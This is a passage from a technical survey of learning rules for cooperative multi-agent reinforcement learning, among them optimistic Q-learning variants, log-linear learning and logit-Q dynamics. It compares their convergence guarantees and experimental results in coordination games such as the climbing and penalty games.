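A's estimate rises to 10 after the first play and stays there after the second. In a game with states, the usual Q-learning target replaces r.

The frequency-maximum heuristic, or FMQ, comes from Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. It leaves the Q-learning update alone and changes how the agent chooses actions. For each action, the agent records the highest payoff so far, Rmax(aᵢ), and the fraction F(aᵢ) of plays that produced it. Boltzmann exploration then uses the score

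E(aᵢ) = Q(aᵢ) + c · F(aᵢ) · Rmax(aᵢ)

in place of Q(aᵢ). With the weight c set to 10, a0 scores 1 + 10 × 1 × 10 = 101 after the first play. After the second, F falls to 1/2 and the score is −0.1 + 10 × 0.5 × 10 = 49.9. The middle action can never score more than 2 + 10 × 1 × 2 = 22, so A still strongly prefers a0.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2007), in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, use two learning rates, α for good news and a smaller rate β for bad news:

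Q(aᵢ) ← Q(aᵢ) + α (r − Q(aᵢ)) if r ≥ Q(aᵢ), and Q(aᵢ) + β (r − Q(aᵢ)) otherwise

With β = 0.01, A's estimate rises to 1 and then falls only to 0.89. Setting β equal to α gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 0 gives a learner that never lowers its estimates.

Lenient learning ignores many low payoffs early on and fewer later. In the version from Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, the agent always learns from a payoff at or above its current estimate. It ignores a lower one with probability

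exp(−1 / (θ T(aᵢ)))

The temperature T(aᵢ) starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent plays that action, and θ sets how lenient the agent is overall. With θ = 1, A's estimate rises to 1 after the first play. After the second, it has a 98% chance of staying at 1 and a 2% chance of falling to −0.1. Once A has played a0 500 times, it ignores 78% of low payoffs, and after 1,000 plays it ignores only 5%.

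In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) tested this schedule with an evolutionary algorithm on a game with a wide peak worth 950 and a narrow one worth 1,050. The algorithm scored each action by its best payoff against several partner actions. Using ten partner actions in the first five rounds and two afterwards gave an average final payoff of 1,047 over 250 runs. With the same total number of payoff evaluations, the best fixed number of partner actions gave 1,042, and a single partner action gave 960.

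### What optimism guarantees when nothing is random

Lauer and Riedmiller proved that distributed Q-learning finds a team-optimal joint policy if neither the payoffs nor the transitions are random. In a game without states, this is because an agent's estimate for each action equals the highest payoff in that action's row or column once the agents have tried every joint action. In the climbing game, A's estimates become 11, 7 and 6, and B's become 11, 7 and 5. Both agents therefore choose their first action and earn 11, and the penalties of −30 have no effect.

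In the penalty game, both agents' estimates become 10, 2 and 10, so each agent has two equally good actions. If each picks one at random, they mismatch half the time. When Matignon and colleagues ran the update without a way to choose between optima, it reached an optimal joint action in 50.6% of 3,000 trials with k = −100.

Lauer and Riedmiller solve this by having each agent keep its current choice until another action has a strictly higher estimate. Suppose (a0, b0) is the first joint action to yield 10. Both agents see a new highest payoff at the same time, so A settles on a0 and B on b0. When (a2, b2) later yields 10 as well, it only ties with the current choice, so neither agent switches.

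This works because the agents learn together from the start. It can fail if a new agent later replaces A while B stays on b0. If the newcomer first receives 10 when B is exploring b2, the newcomer settles on a2. Both agents then estimate the value of their chosen action as 10, so neither switches, and they receive k whenever neither is exploring.

### How optimism mistakes luck for value

Suppose agent A plays a1 repeatedly and receives 14 half the time and 0 the other half. Its partner may be switching between two actions, one of which always yields 14 with a1, so the agents could earn 14 every time. Or the partner may be playing a single action with a random payoff, so a1 is worth only 7 on average. A sees the same payoffs in both cases. An optimistic estimate of 14 is correct in the first case but twice the true value in the second.

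Kapetanakis and Kudenko added this second kind of randomness to the climbing game. In their partially noisy version, (a1, b1) yields 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always yielding 7. The optimum is still (a0, b0), which yields 11. But distributed Q-learners estimate a0 at 11 and a1 at 14, so they settle on (a1, b1), which averages 7.

Hysteretic learning reduces this error but does not remove it. If the agents keep playing (a1, b1), the estimate for a1 settles, on average, where the upward and downward steps cancel:

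α (14 − Q) = β Q, so Q = 14 / (1 + β/α)

With β equal to a tenth of α, the estimate is 12.7, which is still above 11. The estimate falls below 11 only if β/α is more than 3/11, or about 0.27. But when A's partner chooses uniformly at random, a0 looks better to A than the safe action a2 only if β/α is less than 1/7, or about 0.14. No fixed ratio meets both conditions. Lenient learning avoids this conflict by ignoring low payoffs early in training and averaging over all payoffs later, which it can do because the partner's exploration fades during training and reward noise does not.

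FMQ uses the frequency of the highest payoff to separate the two causes. In the partially noisy game, a0 scores 11 + 11c if the agents coordinate on (a0, b0). If they coordinate on (a1, b1), a1 receives 14 only half the time and scores 7 + 7c, so the agents rank the two actions correctly for any positive c. In the fully noisy game, every joint action gives one of two payoffs, and (a0, b0) gives 10 or 12. This lowers a0's score to 11 + 6c, while a1 still scores 7 + 7c, so the agents wrongly rank a1 higher when c is above 4.

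FMQ is also sensitive to exploration. Suppose that A has played a0 50 times before its first payoff of 11. The frequency is then 1/51, and with c = 10 the bonus is about 2 instead of 110. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2008), in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, found that with constant exploration, FMQ reached the optimum of the ordinary climbing game only 23% of the time. They proposed a version now called recursive FMQ, which resets F to 1 whenever an action achieves a new highest payoff. After that, F moves gradually towards 1 when that payoff recurs and towards 0 when it does not. The score becomes

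E(aᵢ) = (1 − F(aᵢ)) Q(aᵢ) + F(aᵢ) Rmax(aᵢ)

This removes the weight c, and the agents reached the optimum in every trial of the same game with constant exploration.

### Results in games without states

In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) compared several of these rules over 500 trials of up to 5,000 plays each. Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times, with 15,000 plays per run. Both groups tuned the methods separately for each game, so their results show what each method can do with good settings. The table gives the share of runs that reached the optimum. The first figure in each cell is from Matignon and colleagues (from their 2008 study for the original FMQ), and the second is from Wei and Luke. A dash means no result.

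| Method | Climbing game | Partially noisy climbing game | Fully noisy climbing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% / 17% | – / 18% | – / 18% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% / 100% | 7% / 28% | – / 39% |
| Original FMQ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% | 21% / 39% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% / – | 100% / – | 58% / – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% / 100% | 82% / 75% | 0% / 26% |
| Lenient learning | – / 100% | – / 99% | – / 90% |

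All the optimistic methods solve the noise-free game. Distributed Q-learning fails as soon as one joint action has a random payoff, and hysteretic learning and both versions of FMQ do much worse when every joint action has one. Lenient learning handles noise best, but Wei and Luke had to adjust its lenience to the noise, setting θ to ten million in the noise-free game, 1,000 in the partially noisy one and 10 in the fully noisy one. With θ at ten million, the agent still ignores over 90% of low payoffs after playing an action 3,500 times, so it is almost a distributed Q-learner. A designer who does not know how noisy the payoffs are would have to find a suitable θ by trial and error.

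The methods differ less in the penalty game. With k = −100, ordinary Q-learning reached a good corner in 97% of the trials by Matignon and colleagues, although Claus and Boutilier found that learners were almost certain to end at the centre with that penalty. The exploration schedule probably explains the difference, because a small change to it can make a carefully tuned Q-learner fail much more often. Matignon and colleagues started the temperature at 5,000 and multiplied it by a fixed factor after each play. Over 1,000 trials per setting, the learners reached the optimum in 97% of trials with a factor of 0.997, 73% with 0.998, 62% with 0.99 and none with 0.9.

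Optimistic learners are also sensitive to their initial estimates. A distributed Q-learner never corrects an estimate that starts too high, and a lenient learner corrects it only late in training. In the climbing game, Wei and Luke's lenient learners did much worse when their estimates started above about 10. Setting the initial estimates to the lowest possible payoff avoids the problem if the designer knows that payoff.

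One lenient agent is usually not enough for a team to reach the optimum. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with an ordinary Q-learner in the climbing game, only 27 of 10,000 runs reached it. Only 7 did with a hysteretic partner, but 9,933 did with a distributed Q-learner. The partners used default settings, so tuning might improve the first two results, but changing the learning rule for only some of the agents is still risky.

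### Random transitions and larger teams

In games with states, a random payoff or transition late in the game distorts the estimates for earlier actions. Matignon and colleagues tested this in a game where one agent first chooses between a safe route that yields 7 and a state where the two agents must match. Matching yields more than 7, and a mismatch loses 100. Over 200 trials, distributed and hysteretic learners always found the better route, while ordinary Q-learners found it 6% of the time. When the safe route instead yielded 14 or 0 at random, distributed Q-learning failed every time and hysteretic learning succeeded in 39% of trials.

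Random transitions cause the same confusion even when the payoff in each state is fixed. In one of Wei and Luke's games, each agent has three actions, and the agents can earn 10 if they reach a good state. The best joint action leads there half the time, and several others lead there 30% or 40% of the time. Distributed Q-learning keeps only the best outcome of each action, and every action sometimes leads to the good state, so all three look equally good. Distributed Q-learning learned the optimal policy in 23% of runs, compared with 27% for hysteretic learning, 53% for ordinary Q-learning and 73% for lenient learning.

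Wei and Luke tested 12 games, eight of them with states. Judged by whether the learned policy played optimally, lenient learning was best or statistically tied for best in 11 games, including all eight with states. The next best method, an extension of FMQ to games with states, did so in eight. But Wei and Luke designed half of the games themselves, some specifically to produce relative overgeneralization, and every game had only two agents.

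More agents mean more mistakes to discount. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them is exploring is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1, the chance that at least one agent explores on a given step is 19% for two agents, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. To keep that chance at 10% with five agents, each agent can explore only about 2% of the time, so the team takes longer to try every joint action.

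Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to as many as five agents and lengthened the trials from 10,000 to 80,000 plays as the team grew. Without noise, every method reached the optimum in at least 91% of trials. In the noisy version, the mediocre joint actions sometimes paid 12, more than the 10 paid at the optimum. With five agents, recursive FMQ reached the optimum in 94% of the noisy trials, hysteretic learning in 56%, ordinary Q-learning in 10% and distributed Q-learning in none. Hysteretic learning reached it in only 14% with four agents, which suggests its results depend heavily on the settings. Recursive FMQ was the most dependable, but it works only in games without states.

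Optimistic learning can also lead a team to incur more penalties. In a simulated hunt, two predators had to catch a randomly moving prey on a grid, with penalties for colliding and for attacking without support. After training, distributed Q-learners made about 25 captures per 1,000 steps and hysteretic learners about 40. Over the last 1,000 test trials, the distributed Q-learners incurred 6,109 penalties, compared with 3,333 for the hysteretic learners and 2,325 for ordinary Q-learners, which made the fewest captures. These figures are averages of only five runs, but one would expect more penalties from agents that ignore bad outcomes.

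The number of agents matters less if few of them interact at once. Matignon and colleagues also simulated a surface with 270 small actuators that push an object towards a goal, with no more than 16 affecting the object at any moment. After 300 trials, ordinary Q-learners needed about 20 steps, compared with three for the best policy without randomness. Hysteretic learners did about as well as ordinary ones. Distributed Q-learning failed because the actuators sometimes acted at random.

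### From tables to neural networks

All these methods store a separate estimate for every action in every state, usually in a table. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, so it can handle far more states. The hysteretic rule is easy to add, because the agent only has to shrink the update whenever the target is below the current estimate. Hysteretic deep Q-networks have worked in common-payoff tasks, but like the tabular version, they perform poorly when rewards are random.

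Lenient learning is harder to adapt to deep Q-learning. When there are very many states, an agent rarely visits any one of them often enough for that state's temperature to fall, so similar states have to share temperatures. Deep Q-learners also train repeatedly on stored experience, some of it collected when their partners behaved differently. An old low payoff may be due to a partner's exploration that has since stopped, so it deserves more lenience than a recent one. One solution is to store with each experience how lenient the agent was at the time.

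*Hybrid Independent Learning in Cooperative Markov Games* replaces the separate temperatures with a single switching time, which the designer has to choose. Its agents learn from the highest payoffs before that time and from average payoffs after it.

Corrado and Hanna's 2025 method for policy-gradient learners changes the data the agents learn from instead of the update rule. Unlike the rules above, it needs a program that can control every agent's actions during training.

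### Choosing a rule

The designer first needs to know whether the environment is random. In a simulator, the designer can test this by freezing every policy, turning off exploration and repeating the same joint action from the same state. Any variation in the payoff or the next state must then come from the environment. The agents cannot run this test themselves while their partners are still learning.

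Of these rules, only distributed Q-learning has been proven optimal, and only when there is no randomness. Yongacoglu and colleagues point out that the evidence for FMQ, hysteretic and lenient learning is purely experimental. A team that needs a guarantee in a random environment has to use a different kind of rule. Other teams can use the table to choose which rule to try first.

| Environment | Number of agents | Rule to try first | Evidence | Main risk |
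|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random payoffs or transitions | Any | Distributed Q-learning with the convention for ties | Proof of optimality | Trying every joint action takes too long in a large team |
| Some random payoffs, no states | Two to five | Recursive FMQ | Optimum in at least 92% of noisy trials | Does not extend directly to games with states |
| All payoffs random, no states | Two | Lenient learning | Optimum in 90% of runs | Lenience must suit the noise |
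| States, with random payoffs or transitions | Two | Lenient learning | Best or tied for best in all eight of Wei and Luke's games with states | Slow, and still failed in 27% of runs of one game |
| States, with random payoffs or transitions | Many | Ordinary and hysteretic Q-learning, compared on the actual task | Moderate success with 270 agents, few of which interacted at once | Neither is dependable when mismatches are costly |

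## Learning rules proven to reach the team optimum

Economists and control theorists have found other rules besides distributed Q-learning that provably bring a team to its optimum, some of them even when payoffs and transitions are random. Most of these rules let agents leave any equilibrium but make them leave poor ones much sooner than good ones. Their weakness is that a team may take a very long time to find the optimum.

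### Log-linear learning

Lawrence Blume introduced log-linear learning in 1993. The agents play the same game repeatedly. Before each play, one agent, drawn at random, revises its action while the others repeat their last ones. The revising agent i chooses action aᵢ with probability

P(aᵢ) = exp(u(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/T) / D, where D = Σ exp(u(b, a₋ᵢ)/T), summed over agent i's actions b

Here a₋ᵢ is what the other agents last played, and T is the temperature. Q-learners with Boltzmann exploration use the same formula, but they apply it to payoffs averaged over their partners' past actions. A log-linear learner uses the payoff against its partners' current actions, so their old mistakes do not make a good action look worse.

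In the long run, the team spends a share of its time on each joint action a equal to

μ(a) = exp(u(a)/T) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(u(a)/T) over all joint actions

To derive this, take two joint actions a and a′ that differ only in agent i's action. The team moves from a to a′ if agent i gets the turn, which has probability 1/n, and then picks its part of a′. The probability of the move is therefore exp(u(a′)/T)/(nD). Since D depends only on the other agents' actions, the reverse move has probability exp(u(a)/T)/(nD), with the same D. It follows that

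μ(a) · P(a → a′) = exp((u(a) + u(a′))/T) / (nZD) = μ(a′) · P(a′ → a)

If the team's joint action has distribution μ, a move from any joint action to another is as likely as the reverse move, so the distribution is still μ after each revision. The team can get from any joint action to any other and sometimes keeps the same one after a revision, so the distribution of its joint action approaches μ from every starting point.

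In the penalty game with k = −10, the two good corners yield 10, the centre yields 2, four cells yield 0 and two yield −10. At T = 1, the corners' share of the time is

2e¹⁰ / (2e¹⁰ + e² + 4 + 2e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.9997

At T = 5 the same calculation gives the corners a share of 0.72 and the centre 0.07. A heavier penalty hurt Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners but does no harm here. With k = −100, the corners' share at T = 5 rises slightly to 0.73.

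Learning favours the corners over the centre because the centre is easier to leave. An agent that leaves the centre gives up a payoff of 2, so the probability of leaving is of order e^(−2/T) per revision. Leaving a corner means giving up 10, so that probability is of order e^(−10/T). As T falls, both probabilities shrink, but the probability of leaving a corner shrinks much faster.

Penna (2018), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, calls a joint action stochastically stable if its long-run share of play stays above zero as the noise vanishes. In the penalty game, each good corner's share tends to one half and the centre's tends to zero. The centre is therefore not stochastically stable, even though it is a strict equilibrium. In any common-payoff game, the stochastically stable joint actions under log-linear learning are exactly the team-optimal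 ones.

### Why the agents have to take turns

The derivation relies on only one agent revising at a time. Suppose three agents each choose one of two machines, and all receive 2 if both machines are used and 0 if everyone chooses the same one. If they revise one at a time, log-linear learning spends almost all its time at the optimum when the temperature is low. Now suppose the temperature is close to zero and each agent independently revises with probability δ before every play.

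When all three agents share a machine, every agent that revises moves to the empty one. If all three revise, they meet again on the other machine, so they escape only if one or two revise, which has probability 3δ(1 − δ). When two agents share a machine and the third is alone, either of the two could move without changing the payoff. If both revise and both happen to move, all three end up together. This has probability δ²/4. Balancing the two flows gives the share of time that the agents spend crowded together:

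δ / (12 − 11δ)

That is 2% for δ = 0.2, 8% for δ = 0.5 and 100% for δ = 1. Lowering the temperature further does not help, because each agent already responds correctly to what the others did last, but the others change their actions at the same moment.

This example is a common-payoff version of a load-balancing game that Penna analyses, in which each agent wants its job on a machine with little other work. His agents have different payoffs, but when jobs are of equal size the game has a potential, and log-linear learning depends only on payoff differences. A team whose common payoff is that potential would therefore behave the same way. Penna shows that with m machines, independent revision can make every allocation stochastically stable, including the one with all jobs on a single machine. The longest queue in that allocation can be almost m times as long as in the optimal one, whereas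 in the worst equilibrium it is less than twice as long.

A designer can limit the damage by making revisions rare. Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023), in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, prove that at a fixed temperature, the long-run distribution under independent revision approaches the distribution under turn-taking as δ goes to zero. Their bound on the difference gets worse as the temperature falls, so a designer relying on it must reduce δ along with the temperature.

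Log-linear learning also requires each agent to know what its other actions would have earned. In *Revisiting log-linear learning*, Marden and Shamma (2012) examine how far such assumptions can be relaxed while only the maximisers of the potential remain stochastically stable. Their variants include one in which agents revise independently and one in which each agent uses only the payoffs it receives.

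### Rules that need only an agent's own payoffs

Marden, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, proposed safe experimentation, one of the simplest such rules. Each agent remembers a baseline action and the payoff it earned. It usually plays the baseline action and occasionally tries another at random. If the agent receives a payoff higher than its baseline payoff, that payoff and whatever action it just played become its new baseline.

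Because all agents receive the same payoff, they update their baseline actions at the same time, so these actions always form a joint action that the team has played. Suppose that two agents start at the centre of the penalty game, and each experiments with probability 0.1, choosing uniformly among its three actions. They improve on their payoff of 2 only if both experiment on the same play and reach an optimal corner, which has probability 0.1² × 2/9. This takes 450 plays on average. After that, they play an optimal joint action 87% of the time. Reducing the experimentation probability to 0.01 raises this share to 98.7% but increases the average wait to 45,000 plays.

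As with distributed Q-learning, one lucky payoff can leave the agents with a baseline that they can never match on average.

Aspiration learning makes joint moves more likely. As Yongacoglu and colleagues describe it, each agent has an aspiration level, the lowest payoff it finds acceptable, and explores more aggressively when it receives less. Because the payoff is shared, a low one leads all agents to explore at the same time. In the penalty game, suppose both agents aspire to 5 and choose uniformly at random whenever they receive less. Both fall short at the centre, and from there they reach a good corner after 4.5 plays on average.

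However, the aspiration level must be set correctly. Agents with an aspiration of 1 are content at the centre and stay there, while agents with an aspiration of 11 are never satisfied and search forever. The version for repeated coordination games that Yongacoglu and colleagues cite therefore adjusts the level during play, and its developers proved stochastic stability results for efficient outcomes.

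Jason Marden, H. Peyton Young and Lucy Pao replaced the aspiration level with a mood. A content agent repeats its benchmark action and very rarely experiments. If its payoff differs from its benchmark payoff, it may become discontent and start choosing actions at random. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a discontent agent that receives u accepts its current action as its new benchmark and becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where ε is a small positive number.

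If the penalty game's payoffs of −10, 2 and 10 are rescaled to 0, 0.6 and 1, and ε is 0.01, each agent accepts the centre with probability 0.16 and a good corner with probability 1. Both agents therefore accept the centre only 2.5% of the times they land on it. Yongacoglu and colleagues report that all stochastically stable outcomes of this rule maximise the sum of the agents' payoffs, which makes them team-optimal in a common-payoff game. The result also covers many games without a potential.

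### Learning the game and coordinating at the same time

These rules apply to games without states, in which an agent can judge a joint action by its immediate payoff. In games with states, later payoffs also matter, and they depend on policies that the other agents are still changing.

Wang and Sandholm solved this problem for joint-action learners in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*. In their rule, optimal adaptive learning, each agent observes every joint action and estimates the payoffs and transition probabilities. From these it calculates Q(s, a), the value of joint action a in state s if the team plays optimally afterwards. A central planner would calculate the same values. The agents must then agree on one of the optimal joint actions.

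Each agent replaces the estimated values in each state with a virtual game. A joint action has a virtual payoff of 1 if its estimated value is within a small tolerance of the best, and 0 otherwise. Wang and Sandholm illustrate this with three agents that have three actions each. Three joint actions yield 10, six yield 5 and the remaining 18 yield −20. The six that yield 5 are strict equilibria in the original game, since the payoff drops to −20 if any one agent deviates. In the virtual game, they and the joint actions one deviation away all yield 0, so an agent can switch actions without lowering the payoff.

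The tolerance must shrink to zero so that agents eventually discard every suboptimal joint action, but more slowly than the estimation errors so that they keep every optimal one. If it shrank too quickly, noise could make one optimal joint action look slightly worse than another, and agents with different noisy payoffs might disagree about which to keep.

The agents then coordinate using a version of Young's adaptive play. Each agent randomly samples k of the last m plays in the current state and picks a best response, in the virtual game, to the others' actions in that sample. It breaks ties at random, which lets the team drift away from joint actions with a virtual payoff of 0. Random tie-breaking could also make the team leave an optimum, so Wang and Sandholm add an exception. If the others do their part of the same optimal joint action in every sampled play, and at least one sampled play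 is optimal, the agent repeats its own action from the most recent optimal play in the sample.

The agents converge with probability one to an optimal equilibrium in any finite game with a common expected payoff, even when payoffs and transitions are random. The proof requires m to be at least n + 2 times k, where n is the number of agents. The agents must also keep trying every joint action in every state while exploring less and less often. However, each agent needs a table with an entry for every joint action in every state, so the rule has the same problem with large teams as the central learner.

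### Independent learners that remember their best recent result

Yongacoglu and colleagues proved the first optimality guarantee for independent learners in games with states and random transitions. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own costs, where a low cost corresponds to a high payoff. The agents work in long phases that start and end at the same time for all of them. In each phase, an agent does the following:

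1. It follows a fixed baseline policy, with an occasional random action, and uses ordinary Q-learning to estimate the cost of its actions. Since no agent changes its baseline during the phase, these estimates can settle.
2. At the end of the phase, it adds up the estimated cost of its baseline policy over all states. This sum is the policy's score.
3. It compares the score with the lowest score from the last W phases, plus a small tolerance.
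4. If the score is low enough, the agent is satisfied. It usually keeps its policy or moves to a better reply, and with a small probability γ it draws a completely new policy at random.
5. If the score is too high, it draws a new policy with a much larger probability κ.

An agent with a better reply switches to it only with some probability. Otherwise, two agents could keep switching at the same time, like the two taxis that both moved to the work trip and then both moved back.

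Agents remember only the last W phases, so they eventually forget a score that was too low because of an estimation error. If they remembered it indefinitely, it would set a standard that no policy can meet. But agents that have spent the last W phases at a poor equilibrium remember nothing better, so even satisfied agents have to experiment occasionally.

For any ε > 0, the joint policy is optimal with probability at least 1 − ε in the long run if the designer chooses a small enough γ, and then a large enough W and long enough phases. The theorem requires that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of joint actions, and that the tolerances and the rate of random actions are below limits that depend on the game. It also covers common-interest games.

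The proof first considers idealised agents that know whether their joint policy is optimal. If agent i has |Πᵢ| deterministic policies, such agents spend at least this share of phases at an optimum:

1 − Σγᵢ / (Σγᵢ + Π(κᵢ/|Πᵢ|))

The sum measures how often agents leave the optimum, and the product is the chance that dissatisfied agents all draw their part of an optimal joint policy in the same phase.

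Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the method on a game with two agents, two states and two actions per agent. If both agents' actions match the current state, the next state is usually the low-cost one. Otherwise, it is usually the high-cost one. The game has one optimal policy and three worse deterministic equilibria. The table shows the share of time the agents spent at the optimum, next to the bound for idealised agents with κ = 1.

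| γ | Bound for κ = 1 | Random search, κ = 1 | Better replies and some random search | Aspiration level set in advance, with better replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.385 | 0.432 | 0.638 | 0.648 |
| 0.01 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.902 | 0.908 |
| 0.005 | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.922 | 0.960 |
| 0.001 | 0.969 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.984 |

The bound predicts the results of pure random search well. At γ = 0.001, the real learners fall slightly below it, presumably because they evaluate their policies from noisy scores. Moving to better replies helps most when satisfied agents experiment often.

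The last column comes from a variant in which each agent has a constant aspiration level. The variant can converge with probability one if this level lies between the score of the optimal policies and the scores of all others, satisfied agents experiment less and less, and the phases are long enough. So the designer needs to know in advance roughly how well the team could do. If the level is too lenient, the agents can settle for a poor policy.

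### Logit-Q dynamics

*Logit-Q Learning in Markov Games* (Sayin and Unlu, 2022) extends log-linear learning to games with states. Agents play in rounds, and their value estimates stay fixed within each round, so each state has a constant payoff table on which they use log-linear learning. They update the values at the end of each round, and the rounds get longer over time. Yongacoglu's agents instead hold their policies fixed while they learn values.

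Donmez and colleagues removed the rounds. When the team visits a state, one agent revises its action using the current estimates Q(s, a), and the others repeat what they last did in that state. The agents then move the estimate for the joint action they played towards the payoff plus γ times the value of the next state, where γ is now the discount factor. The step size shrinks so fast that the estimates change more slowly than the agents' play adapts, so the payoff table in each state is almost constant for long stretches.

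The agents can calculate the value of a state in two ways. One is to average the estimates over all joint actions, weighted by how often the team has played each one there. If the agents take turns, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most

(1 + γ) T log|A| / (1 − γ)²

in the long run, where |A| is the number of joint actions. The other is to use only the joint action the team has played most often. In log-linear learning this is eventually an optimal one at any temperature, so with turns the error vanishes completely. In the penalty game at T = 5, for instance, each good corner takes up 36% of plays and the centre only 7%. Counting plays is enough to identify a corner, even though the team is at one only 72% of the time.

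Donmez and colleagues simulated a game with three states and three agents, each with two actions, using a discount factor of 0.6 and a temperature of 0.05. In ten runs of a million steps, all versions came close to the optimum, though those with independent revision were noisier early on. The formula above gives a maximum loss of 1.04 for this game, which is much too pessimistic because the values lie between 0 and 1.

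The agents need to see the state and all joint actions. The proof assumes they start with the same estimates, though in the simulations they started with different ones and the differences faded. The proof also requires that the team can get from any state to any other under every deterministic policy, a stronger condition than Yongacoglu and colleagues'.

### Almost-sure convergence and high long-run probability

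Almost-sure convergence means that, with probability one, the agents reach an optimum and stay there. A high long-run probability is a weaker guarantee, because the team is only likely to be at an optimum at any given late time and may still leave it. In Yongacoglu and colleagues' simulation, the agents that were at an optimum 95% of the time kept leaving it and finding it again.

| Rule | What each agent observes | Games with states? | Guarantee | Main condition |
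|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear learning | Payoffs of all its actions against the others' last ones | No | High long-run probability | Agents take turns and the temperature is low |
| Safe experimentation | Its own payoff | No | High long-run probability | Payoffs are not random |
| Mood rule | Its own payoff | No | High long-run probability | Experiments are very rare |
| Optimal adaptive learning | State, payoff and joint actions | Yes | Almost sure | Exploration fades but never stops |
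| Phases with an adaptive aspiration level | State and its own cost | Yes | High long-run probability | Phases start and end together |
| Phases with a constant aspiration level | State and its own cost | Yes | Almost sure | The level separates optimal policies from all others |
| Logit-Q with turns and the most frequent joint action | State, payoff and joint actions | Yes | Almost sure, for the policy the agents infer from past play | Every state stays reachable under every policy |

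In logit-Q dynamics, the policy that the agents infer from their most frequent joint actions converges almost surely. Their play itself remains random as long as the temperature is above zero, so a designer should deploy the inferred policy.

All these guarantees assume that every agent follows the rule. A designer who controls the whole team can ensure this. For agents that choose their own rules, *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) proves that common-interest games have a learning rule that each agent has an incentive to adopt if the others do.

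### How long the team may have to wait

Lower noise keeps a team at the optimum for longer but also delays the team's escape from a poor equilibrium. In the penalty game with k = −10, log-linear learners that start at the centre need about e^(2/T) + 3 revisions on average to reach a good corner. That is about 10 revisions at T = 1, 22,000 at T = 0.2 and 485 million at T = 0.1.

The climbing game is harder. To get from the equilibrium with payoff 7 to the optimum with payoff 11, the agents can avoid the −30 penalties but must pass through a joint action with payoff 0. At temperature T = 1, they spend 97.3% of their time at the optimum in the long run, and they take about 3,300 revisions to first reach it from the equilibrium with payoff 7. At T = 0.5, they spend 99.96% of their time at the optimum but take about 2.8 million revisions to first reach it.

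A larger team needs a lower temperature to spend the same share of its time at the optimum. Suppose each agent has three actions, and one joint action yields 10 while all others yield 0. At T = 1, two agents spend 99.96% of their time at the optimum, but ten agents spend only 27% there and twenty agents 0.0006%. The optimum has weight e¹⁰ regardless of team size, but with n agents there are 3ⁿ − 1 other joint actions, each with weight 1.

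The search time of Yongacoglu and colleagues' rule grows in the same way when dissatisfied agents search at random. If ten agents with three actions each have only one optimal joint action in a single-state game, they need 59,049 phases on average to find it, and each phase lasted thousands of steps in the simulations above. With five states, each agent has 3⁵ = 243 deterministic policies, and the team has about 7 × 10²³ joint policies.

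The settings the proofs require can be even less practical. In the simulation with γ = 0.001 and κ = 1, the agents remembered 50 phases and were optimal 95% of the time, but the proof's formula would have required them to remember more than 280 million. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that the method has no built-in tendency to settle on a poor equilibrium than as a guide to choosing W.

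These waiting times apply when the optimum is hidden. If a path to the optimum exists in which one agent changes at a time and each change raises the payoff, better replies can lead agents there without a search through all joint policies. A general learning rule can't depend on such a path, because the largest entry in a payoff table may be anywhere.

### When agents see only part of the state

The guarantees for games with states assume that every agent sees the whole state. In a Dec-POMDP, policies depend on histories of observations instead, so the number of policies grows much faster. With two possible observations at each step after the first, an agent that acts four times can face 15 different histories. With two actions, it has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies, and two such agents have about a billion joint policies. One more step raises the number of joint policies to about 4.6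 × 10¹⁸.

Better algorithms cannot remove this difficulty in general. Finding an optimal joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, and so is finding one within a given small distance ε of the optimum. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, credit these results to Bernstein and colleagues and to Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the problem's size. A NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in that class, so no deterministic algorithm can solve all its cases in polynomial time. Computer scientists do not expect randomized algorithms to do so either.

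The result applies even if a central planner knows the whole game and computes every agent's policy in advance, so no fast method, whether it plans or learns, can guarantee a near-optimal policy in every Dec-POMDP. It still allows slow convergence to the optimum, fast methods for games with special structure, and methods that usually find good policies without guaranteeing them.

Agents can also reach the team optimum in small games. Sokota and colleagues use an idea from control theory, in which an imaginary coordinator sees only what all agents can see. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that specifies an action for every piece of private information the agent might have. Each agent can run its own copy of the coordinator, so the agents need no further communication. The team can then learn like a single agent whose actions are sets of prescriptions.

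Sokota and colleagues compared this approach with other methods on six tiny games, tuning each method and averaging over 32 runs. Q-learning with prescriptions solved all six. Hysteretic Q-learning solved four, ordinary independent Q-learning solved three, and an actor-critic method that used a central value estimate during training solved only one.

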